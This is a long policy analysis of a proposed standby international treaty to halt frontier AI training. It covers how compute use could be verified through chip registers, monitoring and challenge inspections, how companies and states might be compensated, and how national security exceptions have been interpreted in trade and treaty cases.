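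Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's resistance as evidence that he had something to hide.

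The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The same governments failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Checking for such a switch would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they might have revealed how weak its defences were.

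The INF negotiations are more encouraging, because the trade-off became less severe during the talks. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. In the second round, it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This makes the theory a little less reliable for prediction, since negotiators who want a deal enough may find a way to reduce the trade-off. But it also means early technical work can make an agreement possible.

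A halt would be easy to verify in some respects and hard in others. The largest data centres, like battleships, are difficult to hide, since satellites can see them. The use of their chips is harder to verify, as it was with aircraft factories, because a chip used to answer customers' questions today could be used to train a new model tomorrow. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

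Inspecting AI also poses a security risk that inspecting missiles didn't, because anyone who obtained a model's parameters would have a working copy of the model. The gain from cheating may also be very large. If G doubles to 120 in the example, a deal needs at least 90 percent detection to hold, so the parties need better monitoring where they have the most to hide.

### What inspectors would have to check

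A halt would require checks on where the chips are, what they are running and what research people are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first two in detail and separates activities a state has declared from those it has not. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that the operator trained its models as it claims and that the models, data and code obey the rules. They must also confirm that known data centres have no unreported uses and that no hidden data centres exist. The system is roughly as reliable as the weakest of these checks.

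Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps record the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could eventually give separate evidence of compliance, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested under attack.

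The MIRI draft uses most of these methods. Its Article V requires each state to give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of entry into force. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their connections and, where possible, their serial numbers. States must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from the factory until installation in a declared facility. Under Article VII, states accept continuous checks on how the chips are used, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. For research, Article IX suggests interviews, tracking where specialists work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical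 staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

Some of these provisions require only agreed wording. A treaty can forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites, protect whistleblowers from the day it takes effect, and require companies to answer questions about their chips. It can also set how many inspections each side may request and how quickly a host must admit inspectors. Other provisions cannot work without a register, trained staff or new equipment.

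| What to check | Method | What it needs | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data centres | Declarations, satellite images, power data | Mostly existing capabilities | Days or weeks to locate |
| Smaller clusters | Sales records, searches, inspections | A register and inspectors | 100 days for more than 100 chips; two years for the smallest covered clusters |
| Use of chips, from outside | Network taps and power sensors | Research, manufacture and installation | No single figure |
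| Use of chips, from inside | Security features in the chips | New or modified hardware | Two to five years to develop, then time to install |
| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Legal protection and trained interviewers | Relatively little preparation |
| Chips switched off | Inspectors on site | Access and staff | No single figure |

Baker and colleagues' methods don't fully match the MIRI draft, because they study activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, five times the draft's limit. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in only about three weeks. Network taps and on-chip features might also work at this smaller scale, but power sensors may not be precise enough. Drafters who want a low compute threshold should therefore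 ask whether inspectors could verify it, as well as whether it would be safe.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, its assumptions about technology and politics are pessimistic. In its summary of the report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that several possible AI agreements are about as verifiable as the earlier agreements they resemble, which covered sensitive information and dual-use resources. It adds that a scheme that is reasonable for low-sensitivity data may be impractical for state secrets. This supports starting with locations and quantities, which are less sensitive than code and models.

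### How long preparation takes

The two to five years in the table cover only development. The estimate comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and applies to chip features secure enough to withstand a capable government that would face serious consequences if caught tampering. Aarne and colleagues expected less secure options within months. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since the report, so they still counted two to five years from 2025.

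Once the features are developed, they still have to be deployed. Aarne and others estimate that replacing existing chips with new ones might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that modifying old chips would take one or two, but only if governments already know where the chips are. Including development, the total is three to seven years for modified chips and six to nine for new ones. These figures are rough, and much of the literature assumes that governments are trying hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for instance, explicitly assumes substantial political will.

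A standby treaty doesn't have to wait for this hardware. Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors with continuous physical access could handle verification at first. The routine work has precedents, since the IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. If the technical body can't tell what a group of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

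This fallback makes a halt possible with current technology, but highly disruptive. The chips that can train a model also run services the draft would allow, such as ChatGPT and medical research tools. If the halt were activated tomorrow, governments might have to switch off many permitted uses because nobody could verify them. Governments that know this will hesitate to activate it. Better monitoring would make a halt less disruptive and help catch violations, which is a good reason to fund it during the standby period.

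Development of verification systems can also begin without a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend public funding, pilot programmes with willing companies and having friendly experts try to break the systems. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that would have verification cover an AI system's training, its capabilities and whether its developer tested it properly. A halt needs less than this, because inspectors mainly have to establish that large training runs have stopped.

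American and Chinese engineers could run a pilot modeled on the 1988 nuclear experiment. Each side would run an agreed set of jobs on its own cluster while the other measured power use and network traffic from outside. They would learn which kinds of work the instruments can tell apart, and could do so using old models that contain no important secrets. Both governments would then have their own measurements before either accused the other of cheating.

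### Inspections on demand

Routine monitoring covers declared sites. For other sites, the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, which a party can request when it has credible information about dangerous AI activity. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each party can face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the host and the requesting party must approve the inspectors.

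Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if its own Council approves by consensus, so the United States and China could each block every inspection of their own territory. That veto defeats much of the purpose of challenge inspections, and negotiators should remove it before signature, because no government is likely to give it up once it is under suspicion.

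A simple correction would let either government send inspectors to a small number of sites each year without the other's consent. An annual limit protects the host from harassment, and a rule that inspectors may look only for AI chips protects some of its secrets. The chemical treaty gives hosts more time than the draft does, letting them keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. For a data centre, 24 hours is fast enough to confirm that the building and its chips exist. Inspectors would also need records to establish what the chips did the week before, so the duty to keep records has to apply well before the visit.

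How much governments would use this right is uncertain. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, although several accused others of violations. The right may still deter cheating, but nobody has tested whether a major power would comply.

Negotiators must also decide how to treat a state that refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state is hiding something worse. That presumption would have been wrong about Iraq after 1996. A state that refuses access to one building could instead have a short period to answer the inspectors' question another way, such as by showing power records or letting them see only the cooling equipment. If it offers nothing, the other states have better grounds for suspicion. The procedure for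 military sites is harder to settle and depends on the treaty's security exceptions.

### Declarations now, intrusion later

States could accept a chip register when the treaty enters into force and delay inspections of code and workloads until the halt is activated. The test ban's monitoring network shows that governments will pay for a verification system for decades while its most intrusive part remains unused. The 1991 START treaty is a precedent for the register. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons under a confidential agreement, although those locations could have served as a list of targets.

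A register of large commercial data centres would reveal relatively little, since many are public knowledge and satellites can find others. Registering small and military clusters would be more sensitive. Negotiators might therefore begin with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and add smaller ones later. This would cover most of the capacity for very large runs without forcing governments to disclose every laboratory immediately.

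But declarations alone are not enough. North Korea's account of its plutonium was useful because inspectors could compare it with physical evidence and find the discrepancy. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a register based only on official sales could be very inaccurate. The parties would need to check samples of the sales records and visit some of the declared sites during the standby period. These visits could be limited to counting chips, which would reveal much less to a rival than reading the code.

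The rights to inspect code and workloads don't have to take effect until the halt begins, but negotiators have to write them in full beforehand. They also need to choose the inspectors, agree on visas and clearances, and install as much equipment as the owners will accept. Cameras and power meters could stay under joint seal until then, with a yearly test to show that they work. If the parties leave this for later, they will still be arguing over access to buildings when the halt begins.

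The MIRI draft's timetable shows how little time there would be. Its appendix on locating chips gives target dates, counted from entry into force, for registering clusters of each size. It also gives the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach the limit | Target date for registration |
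|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each target falls just before a run that started on the first day could reach the limit. This margin exists only if everything goes to plan. If a sixfold gain in efficiency required cutting the limit to a sixth of its present level, a cluster of 1,000 chips would reach it in about two days, more than a week before its registration date. The appendix also assumes that governments have been tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

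Even these targets would be optimistic if monitoring began only at activation. If the draft's general deadline of 120 days ran from that date, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete ten runs at the limit before the first full register was due, and a cluster of 100,000 could complete about a thousand. Most owners would presumably obey the halt, but their governments would have no way to show this to each other.

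A late start would also leave inspectors without a baseline. They could count the chips they found, but not tell how many had been there a month earlier or which models a company had already trained. A gap in the records might mean cheating, or only that nobody had been required to keep them. The accusations over Soviet nuclear tests lasted for years partly because the data that could have settled them was to be exchanged only at ratification. A halt could not survive a dispute that long.

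Monitoring that begins early can be interrupted before it is needed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A dispute over trade or Taiwan could similarly lead a party to stop reporting to a chip register. The treaty should therefore specify what happens if a party stops reporting during the standby period. It could, for example, give the other parties an immediate right to inspect the sites that party last declared, while the declarations are still fairly accurate.

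## Can compensation be settled before anyone knows who will lose?

A government may accept inspections and still refuse a halt because of what it would cost its companies. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Very little published work covers compensating AI developers for such losses. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly discuss sharing the benefits of AI with states that join, so negotiators would have to rely on precedents from other fields.

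Negotiators may find it easier to agree on who should be paid in ten years because they don't yet know who will lose, but the likely losers from a halt next year are easy to identify.

| Who loses | What they lose | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Profits from models they can't train | They save the cost of training and can sell existing models |
| Chip makers | Orders for training chips, and work on better designs | Production continues, though the MIRI draft lets the Council limit it |
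| Data centre owners | Income from chips they must move or switch off | Permitted uses continue |
| Lenders | Repayments, if borrowers' income falls | Secured lenders are ahead of shareholders in a bankruptcy |
| Leading states | An economic and military lead | Their rivals stop too |
| States hoping to catch up | The chance to build frontier AI themselves | A share in permitted AI, if the treaty offers one |

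The sums are large and change so quickly that a treaty that fixed a sum in February 2026 would have been out of date by May. That February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put the total at $725 billion after their first-quarter results in late April. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

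A halt would destroy only part of this value. The four companies also buy warehouses and ordinary servers, and their data centres could keep running existing models. *The Closing Window* argues that this would make restraint cheaper, but adds that companies are now building on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share that would be lost, but as an illustration, if a halt removed a fifth of the value of one year's spending, the loss would be $145 billion.

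Some of that money might be lost even without a halt. When three of the companies announced higher spending in April, Meta's shares fell more than 6 percent in after-hours trading while Alphabet's rose almost 7 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Investors evidently disagree about which projects will pay off, and a compensation fund shouldn't cover losses on projects that would have failed anyway. A post on the blog Continuations argues that a negotiated pause would benefit the companies because revenue could catch up while spending fell, though it still expects a pause to make the stock market fall.

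### Lost investment and lost advantage

A company that has to switch off its chips can show what it paid for them, but a government that gives up a lead in AI has no comparable record of its loss. The value of the lead depends on what would have happened without the halt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium. It finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy, although there is limited room for this at present. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a race has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000 units, so avoiding the race is worth 100 to each. Winning is worth 200, so a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning expects to gain 120 from the race and would want at least 20 in compensation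 to stop. A rival with a 30 percent chance expects to gain only 60 and would stop without payment.

The state closest to building the dangerous system would therefore be the one to demand money. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, its price would rise to 70. Nobody can check a government's true estimate of that chance, so every government would have a reason to sound less worried than it is. Negotiators should keep lost advantage out of any compensation formula and deal with it through other terms, such as equal limits and reliable inspections.

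### A formula, a fund and a cap

Governments can agree on who pays into a compensation scheme, what it covers and who approves the spending before they know the total, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. China and India stayed out of the original 1987 agreement, partly because it offered poorer countries too little help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrialized countries contribute to the fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. A committee of seven members from industrialized countries and seven from developing countries approves the projects. The parties set the budget for three years at a time, starting with $160 million for 1991–93, plus up to $80 million if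 more countries joined, and reaching $965 million for 2024–26.

A halt could copy this division between a lasting formula and a periodic budget, but it probably could not copy the international payments to industry. The illustrative loss of $145 billion is about 150 times the fund's latest three-year budget. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 as over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China. A fund that paid in proportion to investment would send about three-quarters of its money to American companies, and few governments outside the United States would contribute to it.

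A more plausible rule is that each government compensates its own companies, while a joint fund helps poorer members. The treaty would still need common limits on compensation, because a government could use generous payments to keep a research team and its hardware ready to resume training.

The MIRI draft leaves most questions about compensation open. The members of its Executive Council pay for the treaty's institutions. Its appendix suggests that governments buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs and hides them. Scher and colleagues rate such programmes very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents within a country, but list no use for them for clusters of 10,000 or more. At their 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s,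 buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3.1 billion.

Paying researchers would also be fairly cheap. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes funding former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make it more expensive for rogue states to hire them. If each of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies cost $1 million a year, the total would be $5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the four companies' planned spending. Governments did something similar in the 1990s through an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

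Larger claims would need a body to examine them. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN Compensation Commission received about 2.7 million claims for roughly $352 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, financed by a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and made the last payment in 2022. Claims against a halt would probably be inflated too, so the treaty should require the claims body to consider only verified costs, not forecast profits. The treaty could also cap the total payout. If the cap were $50 billion and valid claims came to $150 billion, each claimant would receive a third of its valid claim.

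Many people will object to paying these companies at all. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun to bail out the industry and should refuse to go further. The objection also applies to compensation for a halt, though it was not written about one, and especially to compensation for investors who knew the risks. But *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, and companies facing an uncompensated loss will probably lobby harder. A levy on permitted AI services would be a reasonable compromise, since the industry would pay much of its own compensation.

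### When compensation encourages building

The date on which capacity is measured can matter more than the amount paid. Suppose a company is considering building a cluster that costs $10 billion and will earn $11 billion if there is no halt. If a halt begins, the cluster can run only existing models and will earn $4 billion. The company puts the chance of a halt at 30 percent. Without compensation, it expects to earn 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 4 = $8.9 billion, so it doesn't build.

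Now suppose the treaty promises to make up the $6 billion shortfall on all capacity in place at activation. The company expects to earn 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 10 = $10.7 billion, so it builds. Because of the promise, inspectors have another cluster to monitor and somebody has another claim to pay.

The table compares this rule with two alternatives. A fixed past baseline covers only chips that a company owned on a date before the negotiations. A declining schedule also covers new chips, but pays a smaller share of the shortfall for chips bought later.

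| Rule | Payment if a halt begins | Expected profit on the new cluster | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0 | −$1.1 billion | No |
| Capacity at activation | $6 billion | +$0.7 billion | Yes |
| Fixed past baseline | 0 for new chips | −$1.1 billion | No |
| Declining schedule, bought in year 1 (80%) | $4.8 billion | +$0.34 billion | Yes |
| Declining schedule, bought in year 3 (40%) | $2.4 billion | −$0.38 billion | No |

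In this example, the schedule encourages building whenever it covers more than about 61 percent of the shortfall, so coverage should start below that level. The real break-even point would vary by company.

Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 had the same defect. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The Kyoto Protocol let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying it and sell them to buyers in industrialized countries. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that the credits would be worth up to €4.7 billion by the end of 2012, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. A factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. The rules excluded new factories and capped credits based on past production, but later research found signs that some factories produced more waste gas when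 they could earn credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Compensation for an AI halt should be based on what stopping costs each company rather than on the halt's value to the world.

The Multilateral Fund handled new capacity better. In July 1995, its committee refused to pay for converting any factory capacity installed after 25 July 1995, which left companies no time to build more. When the parties added HFCs in 2016, they set the cut-off for most developing countries at 1 January 2020, more than three years later. AI companies could build a great deal in three years, so the baseline for a halt should be a date that has already passed when governments first propose it.

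A past baseline becomes unfair as it ages. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. By 2031, a treaty with a January 2026 baseline would compensate companies for chips they had already replaced and give newer companies nothing. The treaty could reduce each payment to zero over perhaps five years, as the original chips lose value. Anyone who invested after the baseline date would bear their own losses.

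States might also build in anticipation of a ban. *The Closing Window* warns that they may stockpile computing capacity before it begins. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar problem near the end of a limit, when developers who expect it to expire use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. Yearly payments for idle capacity could finance that preparation, so a single payment for each chip would be safer.

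### Companies that stop before activation

A company might stop dangerous training years before it has to. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 chips for training on the baseline date. The first soon moves all of its chips to permitted work, while the second doubles its training cluster. If compensation depends on training capacity at activation, the second company is paid for 200,000 chips and the first for none. The first also has little chance of winning compensation in court, because no government made it stop. If compensation depends on capacity at the past baseline date instead, each company is paid for 100,000 chips.

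The American programme to reduce acid rain, enacted in 1990, is a precedent for protecting early restraint in this way. It allocated most emission permits according to how much fuel power plants had burned in 1985–87, so a plant that cleaned up in 1989 didn't lose permits for doing so.

A baseline doesn't repay what the first company lost between stopping and activation. The treaty could add credit for each year of restraint, but any company can claim that it cancelled an enormous training run. Credit should therefore go only to owners who registered their chips with the technical body and let it check that the chips were no longer used for training. A company that stopped because it ran out of money would have to sell its chips and would lose the credit.

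A credit payable only at activation is worth nothing if the halt is never activated, so governments could offer a benefit that starts sooner, such as tax relief or cheaper electricity for registered chips. After activation, those that stopped early could also get priority when applying to do permitted training in fields such as medicine. The treaty should also avoid penalising countries that cut back early, by dividing permitted computing capacity according to the earlier baseline rather than recent use.

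No compensation formula can bring back customers who have moved to a competitor. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because competitors might continue, and a modest credit would probably not have changed that decision.

### Lawsuits over an unfunded halt

If a treaty leaves compensation out, courts may decide it years later. Germany extended the operating lives of its nuclear plants in late 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the plants' owners sued. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out, but ruled that the companies were entitled to some compensation for certain lost rights to generate electricity and for investments they had made in reliance on the extension.

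Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, also brought a claim for about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal. In March 2021, after a decade of dispute, the German government agreed to pay €2.43 billion to four companies, which dropped all their cases. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million.

An investment treaty gave Vattenfall access to the tribunal. Such treaties typically promise foreign investors fair treatment and compensation for expropriation, and let them sue the host state directly. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, but both have such agreements with other countries. The US-South Korea trade agreement, for example, lets Korean companies bring claims over their investments in America.

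These claims would often fail. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its tobacco rules, largely because states may regulate in good faith to protect public health. But a smaller country with many foreign-owned data centres might hesitate to carry out a halt if it faced years of litigation.

American owners could also seek compensation under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Under the MIRI draft, most large owners would keep their chips and could still run old models, so monitoring alone might not count as a taking. An order to switch off every chip in a data centre would give the owner a stronger case.

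A standby treaty has an advantage over a sudden ban because it warns investors. The German court protected companies that had relied on the government's extension, but a company that buys chips after ratification can't easily say that it expected no halt. Governments can undermine this warning by helping to pay for AI projects, because they will then find it harder to argue that the owners should have expected to lose them. The AI Now Institute's examples of government support include direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant for Microsoft.

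Negotiators can reduce the risk by making the claims body the only remedy and requiring owners to waive other claims when they accept payment. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, a later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one on the same subject, but only between states that are party to both. Investors from countries outside the halt could therefore still sue.

A government would avoid some of these disputes by buying the property. *After the AI Crash* (2026), which is about a market crash, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. After a halt, a government could do the same and use the data centres for permitted AI. Much of the purchase price might go to lenders, who usually have to be repaid before shareholders receive anything.

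### Paying states over time

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is a precedent for paying a state to freeze a dangerous programme. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and related facilities. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. An international consortium estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion, and South Korea agreed to pay most of it. The Clinton administration had to ask Congress for oil money each year, and some deliveries were late. Construction of the reactors also fell years behind schedule.

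The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme, the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and the consortium abandoned the new reactors in 2006. The freeze was still useful, but paying over a long period gave each side a way to pressure the other. The parties to a halt could put several years of payments in a jointly controlled account before activation and release them as inspectors confirm compliance. Late appropriations would then matter less, although a dispute over compliance could still stop the money.

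### Benefit sharing and the unfinished annex

States that hoped to catch up in AI would have few stranded data centres to claim compensation for. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome this barrier alone. A halt would preserve their disadvantage, so they have reason to ask for a share in any AI that the halt permits.

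The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also discusses benefit sharing as a way to attract states behind the frontier. It cites work by Claire Dennis and others suggesting that leading states might also welcome benefit sharing as a way to increase their global market share.

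It is less clear where the computers should be. The *Continuations* post would let countries far behind the frontier build more large data centres to serve their own populations. *The Closing Window* favours remote access to existing data centres, because chips spread across many small owners would be harder to control. Remote access is safer for the halt but leaves the recipient dependent on a host that can cut off access. A treaty could reduce that dependence by reserving a fixed share of capacity in several countries and letting recipients switch between hosts.

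The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement shows what can happen when negotiators postpone this kind of bargain. Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025. Under it, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would aim to provide 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of that as donations. Governments left the details to an annex, and at the end of 2025 they still disagreed about the terms on which companies would receive the samples and data.

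The agreement can't open for signature until governments adopt the annex, which was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. Waiting for the annex would have delayed signature by a year even if it had been finished on time. The wait protects poorer countries from giving up their samples in return for a vague promise, but it also holds up the parts of the agreement that everyone already accepts.

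A standby halt could avoid that delay by letting the chip register and inspections begin while negotiators finish the details of benefit sharing in an annex. The main text would need to set a default share of computing capacity that applies if they miss their deadline. It should not make activation depend on the annex, because a government could then block the halt by refusing to agree on the money.

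## Can a national security exception be written without emptying the halt?

Money may persuade companies to accept a halt, but it is unlikely to satisfy a defence ministry that wants to keep training models in secret. A treaty could accommodate the ministry with a carve-out, which places military activity outside the treaty. An army could then train a large model without breaking a rule or having to explain itself. The treaty could instead include an exception, which keeps the duty to stop but lets a state set it aside for security reasons. The state has to invoke the exception, so the other parties at least learn that something is happening.

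An exception may be self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it claims the right to decide whether it applies. Otherwise, a court or another body can review the state's decision. The difference can depend on a few words. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of WTO law, lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Other treaties use only the word "necessary".

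### What tribunals have reviewed

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbours and American support for armed rebels. Nicaragua relied partly on a 1956 friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. In its 1986 judgment, the Court contrasted this wording with GATT Article XXI and decided for itself what was necessary. It ruled that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not be necessary. It also rejected this justification for the American trade embargo of May 1985, because it saw no evidence that policies Washington had criticized for four years had suddenly become a threat to essential security. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

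The treaty wording in *Djibouti v. France* (2008) was closer to Article XXI. Djibouti had asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 convention let either country refuse such a request if it considered that complying was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. The Court accepted that France had very wide discretion, but France still had to act in good faith and for a reason the convention allowed. The French investigating judge had refused because the file contained intelligence documents, and the Court considered this reason sufficient. France lost on a smaller point because the convention also required it to give reasons for refusing, and it had not given them to Djibouti.

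In 2019, a panel became the first tribunal to interpret Article XXI itself. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that there had been an emergency since 2014 and that only Russia could judge what its security required. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the panel's report. Under Article XXI, an action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The panel asked whether the words "which it considers" let each state decide if it was in one of these situations. It concluded that they did not, because the list would then place no limit on what states could do.

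The WTO panel therefore claimed the right to review Russia's use of the exception, a point Mayer Brown stressed in *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019). The panel let Russia define its own security interests and decide what was necessary, provided that Russia acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia met these conditions, so the panel found no breach. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, describes this outcome as unusual at the WTO. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) take the report to mean that members cannot decide unilaterally whether they may use the exception, and that later panels can check for abuse.

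A harder test came in December 2022, when four panels with the same three members ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had brought the cases, as Raja (2022) reported in *Trade*. According to Kobayashi's commentary, *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, the panel in the Chinese case held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the one the United States claimed was not.

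The *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), based the American defence on grammar, arguing that the verb forms in the French and Spanish texts show that the clause concerns a state's belief and not an objective fact. But *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) recounts that the United States also argued in its closing statements that there had been an emergency. USTR (2022) rejected the rulings the day they were issued and said that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review national security.

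The drafting record only partly supports that history. In July 1947, the American delegate said that a general exception for security measures would "permit anything under the sun", so his government had tried to limit it. He added that in wartime a country must be able to determine its own security interests. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to a WTO appeals body that had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments. According to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

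| Case | Wording | What the tribunal reviewed | What it left to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) | "Necessary" | Whether the measures were necessary | No final say on necessity |
| *Djibouti v. France* (2008) | If the state "considers" that harm is likely | Good faith, and whether France had a permitted reason and stated it | Whether releasing the file would harm its interests |
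| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | "It considers necessary", in listed situations | Whether there was an emergency; good faith; a plausible connection | Which interests were essential and what they required |
| US steel and aluminium (2022) | The same | Whether the situation was as grave as war | The necessity of a measure, but only in a listed situation |

A tribunal can therefore review a clause containing the words "it considers" if the treaty also lists the situations in which the clause applies or requires the state to give reasons. But the tribunals largely accepted the state's judgement in 2008 and 2019, and when they rejected it in 1986 and 2022, the United States did not comply. In a halt, a ruling would matter mainly because it could free the other parties to respond.

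A halt could not safely copy Article XXI, even with a tribunal to apply it. The 2019 panel said an emergency could include heightened tension, crisis or general instability around a state. A standby halt would probably begin in such conditions, so governments could invoke the exception from the first day. Article XXI also lets a country withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Under a similar clause in a halt, a government could refuse to register its chips or let inspectors in, and it would never have to disclose any AI training.

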